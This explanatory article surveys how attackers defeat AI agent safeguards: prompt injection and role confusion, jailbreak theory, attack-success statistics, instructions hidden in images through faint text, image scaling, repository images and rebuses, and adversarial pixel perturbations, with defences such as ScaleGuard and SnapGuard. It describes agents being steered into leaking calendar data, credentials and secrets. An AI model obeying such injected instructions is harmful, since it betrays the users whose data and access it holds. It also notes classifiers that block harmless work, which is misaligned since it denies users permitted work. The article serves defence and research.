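# How attackers get past the safeguards of AI agents: hidden instructions in images, social engineering, split-up requests and low-resource languages

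## AI agents, their safeguards and how attacks are measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads an input, calls a tool such as a browser, a terminal or an email program, reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. An agent that goes wrong can produce bad text, as a chatbot can, but it can also delete files, send messages or spend money with whatever access its user has granted. Developers therefore add safeguards, which include anything intended to stop harmful use, from how the model is trained to limits on what the surrounding software will carry out.

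Attackers get past these safeguards in several ways. They hide instructions in images that the agent will process. They use social engineering (persuasion, pretence or false authority) on the model. They split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. They also write in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

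### One turn of an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the provider's system message, a list of available tools, the developer's instructions, a note on permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. The software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that represent fragments of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply.

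That reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the outside software to do something. If it is a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the same prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model outputs a command to print the file, the software runs it, and the full text of the README is added to the context, which is everything the model receives as input for its next step. The next tool call depends on all of this context, including any sentence a stranger has added to the README. Images can enter the context too. An agent that works through a graphical interface takes screenshots, and whatever is on the screen becomes input to the next step, along with the system message and the user's request.

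### Why orders and content run together

Older software largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A recruiter's system that scores CVs can therefore follow a hidden instruction in a CV to approve the candidate.

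A model can act on a request in the text it is processing even when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) asked a model to summarise emails and told it to ignore any requests inside them. One email asked its human recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it.

The same researchers turned the problem into something measurable. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra instruction *x*. Run the model *g* once with *x* among the instructions and once with *x* among the data, and compare the outputs:

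separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here D is any measure of how different two distributions of outputs are. A model that treats instructions and data alike behaves the same in both cases and scores zero. In practice, Zverev and colleagues checked whether a particular word appeared in the output. For example, the task might be to classify a text as positive or negative, with a question about the name for a group of crows inserted into the text. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has answered the question instead of classifying the text. Over 9,160 such items, no model they tested separated instructions from data well, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful.

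Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since put much more work into teaching models which roles take priority, but there is recent evidence that labels still don't fully determine which role a model assigns to a text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a small classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activations alone. When they applied the classifier to real conversations, text written in the style of a user still registered as user text at 76–88%, even when it was labeled as tool output.

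The researchers also planted one fixed command in web pages, varied the text around it, and ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The internal measurements fit David C's account closely, but they cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and may not carry over to the largest systems. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to repair the fault by changing the architecture. It rotates the internal representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions from the start, and its models do separate the two better.

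### The user as attacker and the third party as attacker

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in content that an agent reads while working for the user, who is the victim or at least a bystander. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this agent hijacking in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The idea dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which already included an injection delivered through an image.

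Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a typical case. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to some address, and a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, threatening every agent that reads it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. A jailbreak asks for something harmful, so a model that recognises harm can refuse. An injected instruction may be ordinary ("forward these messages") and wrong only because of its source. As Zverev and colleagues point out, training a model to reject harmful requests does little to stop such instructions. Researchers use the terms loosely, and some count certain jailbreaks as prompt injection too.

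### The safeguards

After pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, alignment training teaches it to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and prioritize instructions according to their source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary training data reinforces this prioritization, because system prompt instructions are almost always followed in that data. As a result, if the surrounding software mistakenly gives an attacker's text a privileged label, the model gives that text more influence. Even when the labels are correct, a model can give a lower-priority request too much weight, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

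Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser outer safeguards, in a coding agent with no additional safeguards running. The company gave the model 61 malicious requests, ten times each. With alignment training alone, the model refused 90.3% of the time, and it helped with 98.4% of permitted requests on sensitive topics.

Classifiers and probes monitor the model from outside. A classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks them. A probe is usually a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Anthropic runs probes on tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding product also has a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. Some of Anthropic's classifiers pass a suspicious request to an older model instead of refusing it. Anthropic acknowledges that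 its cybersecurity classifiers still raise false alarms and block some harmless work.

Permissions and confirmations limit what an agent can do, whatever the model has read. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own rules on file and network access. Its prompt also includes instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

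David C puts the most emphasis on fixed rules in ordinary software, because they do not depend on a model's judgement. He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing, a rule that came from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads email from strangers should then have only the tools one would give a stranger. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people want agents to do.

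### Two explanations of why alignment training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two. One such attack told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Text that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal, so the model tended to comply. Replacing the phrase with "Hello!" eliminated the effect on GPT-4.

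The other reason safety training fails is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can understand some kinds of requests that it was never trained to refuse. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and they answered requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues also give translation into other languages and the splitting of sensitive words as examples.

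Their attacks worked on more than 96% of the prompts they tried, including all 32 drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. On six later OpenAI models, including the GPT-5 family, Ye and colleagues report success rates of only 0–4% for plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks. But an unfamiliar attack that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 17–52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and over 80% on the other three. This pattern of resisting known attacks but not a new one is roughly what mismatched generalisation predicts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also supports this explanation, with evidence that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed in combination. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and considers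 the causes poorly understood.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and a larger model has more abilities that safety training must cover. The old attacks now mostly fail, but this hardly refutes the argument, since developers have expanded their safety training as well as their models.

| Method | Usual attacker | Safeguard it mainly avoids | Explanation it fits |
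|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in images | A third party who plants the image; sometimes the user | Training on whose instructions count; filters that read only text | Mismatched generalisation, often with competing objectives |
| Social engineering | The user; sometimes a third party | Training to refuse harmful requests | Competing objectives |
| Decomposition attack | The user | Refusals and classifiers that judge one request at a time | Mismatched generalisation, loosely |
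| Low-resource languages | The user | Training and classifiers built mostly on widely used languages | Mismatched generalisation |

Low-resource languages and social engineering fit the scheme easily. A request "for research" sets helpfulness against caution, and a request in a low-resource language uses one that the model can understand but has had little training in refusing in. Hidden instructions fit less neatly, because Wei and colleagues were writing about users who attack chatbots. Still, a model's ability to read text in images may well go beyond what its safety training covers, and there is also a conflict between following instructions and ignoring those from the wrong source. Decomposition fits worst. Splitting a forbidden word into syllables hides something the model should have caught, whereas each part of a well-split task may be a request the model is right to answer, so the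 failure lies in judging each request separately.

### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack achieves its aim. These can be very different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published rates usually count goals reached, however many attempts each goal took. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

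1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%. The number 392 is from a real comparison, in which researchers gave their own attack the best of 392 responses per prompt, gave an older attack a single response, and reported 89% against 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took a set of supposedly harmful prompts and sent them to Llama 2, a model from 2023, with no jailbreak at all. Fifty samples per prompt were enough for a success rate of 83%. (Some of the prompts were hardly harmful; one asked for tips on adult dating apps.)

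Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The test used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes, against an agent working in a graphical interface with extended thinking and no additional safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but with 200 attempts per goal, Shade reached 78.6% of the goals.

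At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives almost exactly 100% for 200 attempts and passes the published 78.6% by the eighth. So the goals cannot all have been equally hard, and attackers must have reached some quickly while failing at others in all 200 attempts. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were fourteen goals and that attackers reached eleven of them here. Both published figures would follow if three goals were never reached and each of the other eleven had a success rate of about 22.7% per attempt. The real rates surely varied more, but even a goal with a 1.5% success rate would have had a 95% chance of being reached within 200 independent attempts. With so few goals, small differences between models also mean little, since one goal more or less moves the rate by seven points.

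Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreaks of several leading models on 159 harmful prompts. The success rate for each individual prompt climbs towards 100% as fast as the formula predicts, but the average across prompts climbs far more slowly because a few very resistant prompts hold it down. The paper describes this average with a power law: the negative logarithm of the success rate after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), for some constant b. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, but it also finds that the spread of difficulty across prompts determines the shape of the curve.

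The number of attempts is also informative only if the attempts differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which all hundred attempts at each goal used the same prompt on a model with its randomness switched off, so they amounted to little more than one attempt. It recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

Another model usually judges whether an attack has succeeded, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is correct on 80% of each system's outputs. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

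Anthropic cautions that rates in real use would probably be lower than its own figures, because Shade is a strong adversary that Gray Swan optimised against Claude, the scenarios were simple and the agent could always find the planted text. A fixed list of old attacks can instead understate the risk, since a model may resist every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to a new one. In the competition that CAISI describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. On a Gray Swan benchmark, 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. That benchmark reuses attacks from earlier competitions and does not adapt them to the model, so its figures are not comparable with the 78.6%.

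## Text in images that people overlook and models read

An agent's context can include screenshots, photos that a user uploads, and pictures that the agent opens in a project folder or on a web page. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can read the writing in all of these. An attacker who plants an instruction in an image needs the model to read it and people to miss it. Current models read so well that attackers put most of their effort into hiding the text from people.

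### From the file to the model

*Securing Agentic AI*, by NVIDIA's in-house team of attack testers, describes how Meta's Llama 4 processes images and text together. Software first resizes the image, splits it into tiles and rescales the pixel values to a standard range. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, then turns each small patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A further step converts these vectors into the same form as the vectors that represent text tokens. The software also turns the user's words into tokens and puts placeholders where the image belongs. The patch vectors replace the placeholders, and the model processes the whole sequence at once.

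Pictures of words are close to the words themselves in this shared space. An image patch showing STOP on a road sign gets a vector similar to that of the typed word. This is partly why these models are good at reading signs, charts and scanned letters.

Many older systems first used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn pictures of writing into typed text, then passed that text to a language model. Developers could filter the text in between or label it as coming from a picture. They can't do this when image patches go straight into the sequence. Special markers show where an image starts and ends, and the message around it has a role, but nothing separates the writing from the rest of the picture or identifies who wrote it. If a user uploads a photo of a street, the sentence on a billboard arrives as part of the user's message. Text in a screenshot arrives as tool output, which should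 have a lower priority, but Ye and colleagues' experiments with typed text suggest that the label alone won't ensure that a model treats it that way.

### Text in plain view and text too faint to notice

The simplest method is to put the instruction in the image as readable text. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a person in a photo wears a T-shirt with a line of code that prints "Hello, World", and a model given the photo writes the program. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) compared planted text with pixel changes found by optimisation. Planted text worked better on large models and needed little computing power. The result on large models is plausible, since they tend to be better at reading text.

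People can miss text in plain view because agents do much of their work unattended and because the text can look ordinary. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping page on which the user wants the agent to press "Buy Now". The attacker has added a line that most people would take for an advertisement. It tells visitors to click the link below, and the agent clicks it.

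Other attackers make the text too faint for people to see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces white text on a white background from early search engine manipulation to a recent US court filing. The trick works differently in images than in documents like that filing. A document stores its words separately from their colour, so a program can extract them even when they are invisible on the page. But an image stores only pixels, so text in exactly the same white as its background would be unreadable to a model too. The attacker has to use a slightly different shade that people miss but the vision encoder picks up.

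AI browsers are an obvious target because they look at pages on behalf of someone who has already signed in. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison discusses a report by Brave, which makes a competing browser, that Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers are vulnerable to instructions hidden in screenshots. Brave's security team warned that a user who merely asks such a browser to summarise a Reddit post could lose money or private data to an attacker.

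### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Large images take more computation to process, so software often shrinks them before the model receives them. An attacker who knows how the software shrinks images can prepare one that has no readable text at full size but contains a readable instruction after shrinking.

For example, an attacker might start with a row of 16 light grey pixels, each with a value of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and turn two of them black. The software then has to reduce the row to four pixels.

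| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size row | 0, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Keep the first pixel of each group | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Average all four | 150 | 200 | 150 | 200 |

Keeping one pixel in four turns the row into alternating black and light grey, although the attacker changed only two pixels in sixteen. Averaging each group of four instead reduces the difference between the dark and light pixels from 200 to 50. A real image shrinks in both directions, so each new pixel represents a block of 16, and one black pixel in that block lowers the average only from 200 to 187.5. The attacker would have to blacken the entire block to get a black pixel from averaging, and anyone looking at the original could see that.

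Much real software falls between these extremes. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, calculates each new pixel from a 4 × 4 block of old ones and gives some of them far more weight than others. If an image shrinks eightfold in each direction and the software doesn't enlarge the block to match, 48 of every 64 original pixels have no effect on the result.

The attacker starts with an ordinary image S and looks for a small change Δ. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for success. The altered image A = S + Δ must be indistinguishable from S, and its shrunken version must be close to the attacker's target image T.

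Xiao and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack in 2019. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates it with a photo of a sheep that becomes a wolf when shrunk. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that Xiao and colleagues exploited the scaling functions of standard software libraries and also fooled commercial cloud services whose workings they could not inspect. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to the interaction between the distance separating the points a scaling method samples and the size of the window of pixels it combines at each point. When the windows are too small for the distance, the pixels between them have no effect on the smaller image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an attacker therefore needs to know the scaling method and the final size but nothing about the model.

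The targets in those years were mainly image classifiers that accepted a single small size, and attackers wanted to cause a wrong label or corrupt the training data. Newer models accept more sizes, but the products built around them still shrink images. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack that exploits this in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The researchers gave the agent an innocent-looking image. When the software shrank it, an instruction appeared, and the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address.

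The user never saw the shrunken image. The agent also did not ask for approval, because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that automatically approved every tool call. The hidden text would have achieved much less without that setting.

The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers) and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image while the model received the shrunken one. Because products shrink images in different ways, the researchers first had to identify each product's method from the distortions it produced in test patterns. Trail of Bits did not measure how often the attack succeeds.

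Zeeshan and Satti used a program that adjusted the image after each reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report success in 87 to 91 of 100 trials, depending on the search method. But they tested only one model and 20 images, and their measure of manipulated decisions counts any unintended classification or response, so a success may be much less serious than stealing calendar data.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran a larger test in November 2026, described in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They hid each of 30 instructions in 10 kinds of busy scene, such as woven fabric and dense foliage. They then asked four commercial models to describe each of the 300 images and report any text, once at 512 × 512 pixels and once shrunk to 64 × 64. They counted an attack as successful only if the model missed the instruction in the large version and recovered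 it from the small one.

This happened in 58.75% of cases on average, ranging from 54% to 63% across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The 64 × 64 size was a stress test, though, and the average fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336.

Zhao and colleagues also put the images on web pages and sent agents to them. Agents that recovered the hidden text mostly did not obey it. The Gemini agent reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for baseline images. If each figure covers all 300 images, that is 12 harmful actions compared with 7. The GPT-4o agent's figures were 3.67% and 1.67%.

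These images differ from the toy example in one important respect. The lettering seems to lie in the brightness of whole regions, with fine texture covering it at full size. Suppose one group of four pixels is 20, 180, 20, 180 and the next is 60, 220, 60, 220. Neighbouring pixels differ by 160, which drowns out the difference of 40 between the groups. Averaging removes the texture and leaves 100 next to 140. The method that weakens the older attack therefore brings this one out. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, averaging, blurring and JPEG compression did almost nothing: the attack succeeded 67–69% of the time with them and 68% without. (The researchers measured only what models could read, and they don't claim that people would miss the text.)

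### Images in code repositories

Coding agents open image files while they work, but the people who review the code often don't. Two demonstrations in July 2026 exploited this.

DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker puts near-invisible text in an image in a public repository, and a user later points a model to that repository for an ordinary task. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which would have given the attacker full access, and the developer got no sign of the addition. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible. DeepKeep says it manipulated models that would have refused the same kind of attack in typed text. The company disclosed the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic.

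The announcement says that success rates varied between models but does not give them, so readers cannot tell whether the attack works often or rarely. The company, which has something to sell, also exaggerates when it says that the method had received almost no academic attention. *Not what you've signed up for* had included an injection through an image three years earlier.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes the other attack, GhostCommit, developed by an academic team called the ASSET Research Group. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project, that includes an image containing instructions and a file called AGENTS.md, which projects use to set conventions for coding agents. In this file, the attacker tells agents to trust the image. Later, when someone gives an agent an unrelated task, the agent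 opens the image, reads files that hold passwords or keys, and writes their contents into the code in a disguised form.

The text in the image does not have to be faint, since the attack relies on reviewers checking the code and skipping the picture. According to ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets*, 73% of merged pull requests in active repositories had no substantive review by a person or a bot. The researchers told the affected vendors and published a proof of concept.

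The team's most useful finding is that the software around a model affects whether the attack works. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and Antigravity, two coding tools. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same convention and refused, explaining that passing on secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the team tried. As Malwarebytes notes, the surrounding software determines which files to load, which conventions to trust and which guardrails to apply. AGENTS.md probably helps the attacker considerably, because agents are supposed to follow that file and the image inherits some of its authority. A list of susceptible models, like DeepKeep's, is therefore incomplete unless it includes the tools in which they ran.

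### Instructions without words

A picture can also convey an instruction without containing any text. NVIDIA's testers showed a model pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model interpreted them as a rebus for "print hello world" and wrote the code. A picture of a cat next to a document worked too, because `cat` is the Unix command that displays a file.

The models' visible reasoning included a step about deciphering image puzzles. Developers train models to solve visual puzzles because users want them to reason about images, so developers can't easily remove this ability. Still, NVIDIA presents demonstrations but no success rates. An agent doing another job would have to notice the pictures, take them for a puzzle, solve it and treat the answer as an order. That seems much less likely than obeying a plain sentence, but the attack matters for defence because a filter that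 looks for suspicious words would find none.

### Defences for images and where they fail

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If they must shrink or otherwise transform an image, they should show the user exactly what the model receives. Such a preview helps someone who uploads a single image and looks at it, but it does little when an agent collects its own images, since nobody will check hundreds of screenshots. A preview also doesn't make faint text easier to see, and in GhostCommit any reviewer could already have opened the image. Trail of Bits considers explicit confirmation before sensitive tool calls more important than any measure specific to images.

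Software can compare an image at different sizes so that a person doesn't have to. Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, which uses a model to read the text in the large image and in nine smaller versions. It rejects the image if the smaller versions consistently contain text that the large one lacks. On 70 attack images, it cut the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 clean images. The researchers then retrained their image generator on attacks that had slipped through, and ScaleGuard still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

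The absolute figures are uncertain because they depend on what counts as recovering the text. Without a defense, the rate was 61.4% under the first judge and 15.7% under a stricter one, although ScaleGuard reduced it under both. Each image needs ten readings, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long these take. ScaleGuard checks for disagreement between sizes, so an instruction that is legible at every size gives it no basis for rejection.

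Another approach is to extract the text with OCR and screen it before the model acts, which restores the checkpoint that older systems had. DeepKeep found that skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated OCR but left it readable to the model. NVIDIA's rebuses contain no text to extract. Even successful extraction may not help much. Du and colleagues ran OCR on their test images and gave the results to five detectors designed for typed text. The best caught 29% of attacks on average, and the other four caught 0% to 7%. Many of the attacks conceal their cues or don't put them into words. The OCR model also took 79 seconds per screenshot, too long for an agent that needs a new screenshot every few seconds.

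Contrast checks are meant to catch faint text. In one method, software inverts every pixel brighter than a cut-off and leaves the rest alone. If a page is white (255), the hidden text is pale grey (230) and the cut-off lies between them, the background becomes 0 while the text stays at 230. The difference grows from 25 to 230, making the text easy for OCR to read. If both shades lie on the same side of the cut-off, the difference stays at 25. Legitimate pages also often contain low-contrast elements, such as greyed-out buttons and empty form fields, so a system that treated all pale text as an attack would raise frequent false alarms.

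SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues published in April 2026, uses this inversion as one part of a detector for agents that work from screenshots. It runs before the agent acts and needs no large model. One branch measures how much the sharpness of detail varies across the screenshot x:

φ(x) = average of |∇x|² − (average of |∇x|)²

Here |∇x| is the size of the change in brightness around each pixel, so φ is the variance of those changes. A normal web page has a high φ because it mixes photos, text and empty space. Du and colleagues observed that malicious images tend to be smoother. Two benign examples scored around 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats any image scoring below 4,450 as suspicious. Du and colleagues chose that threshold so that this test would flag at most 5% of benign images.

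The other branch runs OCR on the original screenshot and the inverted copy, then searches the combined text for prompts to interact with something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions. In one example, the inverted copy of a harmless-looking government form revealed fragments of a hidden order to abandon the user's task. Without the inversion, SnapGuard's average detection rate fell from 66% to 57%.

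Du and colleagues tested the whole SnapGuard system on 2,185 malicious and 948 benign samples. It caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight kinds, wrongly flagged 4% of benign embedded images and 14% of benign screenshots, and took 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, caught 55% and flagged no benign samples, but took 14.5 seconds per image. SnapGuard scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.71 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

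SnapGuard's lead depends on the kind of attack. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, is slow but did better on the five attacks that place readable wording or interface elements on a page, catching 88% on average to SnapGuard's 77%. The other three attacks alter pixels in ways that people barely notice. GPT-4o caught almost none of these, while SnapGuard's detection rates on the three were 75%, 53% and 13%.

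The false alarms would be a serious problem. If each benign screenshot had an independent 14% chance of setting off the detector, an agent that took 20 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Real screenshots from one task resemble one another, so the alarms would probably cluster, but an agent that stopped for each alarm would still leave many tasks unfinished. Attackers can also reword an instruction so that it matches none of the four kinds of cue, and they can avoid smooth images. The fabrics and foliage in which Zhao and colleagues hid their text are full of fine detail, which SnapGuard's first test treats as a sign that an image is safe.

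## Images altered pixel by pixel to steer a model

An attacker can also steer a model by slightly changing many of the pixels in an ordinary picture, without giving the model any text to read or puzzle to solve. The attacker uses a computer search to find changes that make the model likely to produce a chosen output. These changes are called adversarial perturbations. To a person, the picture looks the same or a little grainy. Researchers first used adversarial perturbations to make image classifiers give wrong labels, but an attacker can also use them to make an agent output a command.

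### The search for the right pixels

Let x be the original image, p the text in the model's context, and y the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise −log P(y | x + δ, p) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

P(y | x + δ, p) is the probability that the model outputs y given the altered image x + δ and the text p. This probability rises as its negative logarithm falls. The index i runs over the colour values in the image, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each on a scale from 0 to 255. No value may change by more than ε, so if ε is 8, a value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208.

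A program first calculates the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would make y more likely, and by how much. It then moves all the values a little in the direction that makes y more likely, pulls back any that have gone beyond ε, and repeats. This method, called projected gradient descent, changes only the picture and not the model.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose moving any one of them by 1 raises the log-probability of y by only 0.00001. If the effects added up, moving all of them by 8 would raise the log-probability by about 12, which multiplies the probability by roughly 170,000. In real models the effects don't simply add up, so the program has to recalculate the gradient after every step.

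### Full access and transfer

Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internal weights, which researchers call white-box access. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. The makers of closed models such as GPT-5 let outsiders send inputs and read replies but keep the weights private. An attacker can still optimise an image on an open model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the image also works on the closed model.

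In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to create images designed to make it output a fixed sentence containing a link, put the user's private text into a command to send an email, or comply with harmful requests. With ε, the limit on how much each pixel could change, set to 2, the first two attacks never worked. With ε at 4, the three attacks succeeded 94%, 80% and 76% of the time, respectively. The researchers optimised each image over thousands of user requests at once, so a single image also worked with many new requests.

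The images worked only on the models they were optimised for. Those made for LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model, and those made for BLIP-2 had a 0% success rate on LLaVA. An image optimised for two models together had success rates of 99.8% and 80.6% on those models, but still 0% on BLIP-2.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) repeated this on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the models they were optimised against, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. They almost never worked on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the ones attacked, and optimising against eight models at once didn't help.

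The images transferred only between closely related models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, images optimised against the first raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers, as rated by a judge, from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. Optimising against eight near-copies of a target brought the target's score close to its ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable image jailbreaks does not show that none exist.

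Pixel changes developed on open models can now make leading closed models describe an image wrongly. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) alters pictures so that a model describes a different scene. In one example, a model described a picture of a duck as a rusty metal object lying in water. The method covers parts of the picture, measures how much an open model's description changes each time, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that affect the description most. It then optimises the image on a set of open vision encoders.

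The images were created without querying the closed models, and they succeeded on 93% of 100 pairs of pictures with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier method had reached 96% on GPT-5 but only 9% on Claude, so resistance varies a good deal between models and attacks. The bar for success was fairly low. The model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture needed a similarity score of only 0.3. The descriptions contained all three of the target's keywords in only 19% of cases with GPT-5, 16% with Gemini and 10% with Claude.

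Vision encoders are probably similar enough that if several of them encode a picture as rusty metal, another will too. An exact sentence or command depends on how a particular language model responds to the encoder's output, and that seems to transfer much less between models. Bailey and colleagues made the same distinction between changing the data in an image and hiding an instruction in it.

### Why an agent is a harder target than a chatbot

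Someone attacking a chatbot can often supply the whole image, but someone attacking an agent usually controls only part of the screen, such as an advertisement, a product photo or a post. The perturbation has to work whatever appears around it, whatever the user has asked for and however many steps the agent has already taken. It also has to still work after the screenshot is resized.

The attacker therefore minimises the average of the same quantity over many requests and screenshots. The search takes longer, and a solution may not exist within the bound.

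According to *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a parser also has to turn the model's output into an action, and that action has to change the state of the computer. The parser may reject output with a misplaced bracket. If the action is valid but the wrong window is active, the keystrokes go to the wrong place. An attack that gets an agent to produce most of a command may therefore have no effect, even though getting most of a forbidden answer from a chatbot would still count as a failure of its safeguards.

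### Malicious image patches on a computer screen

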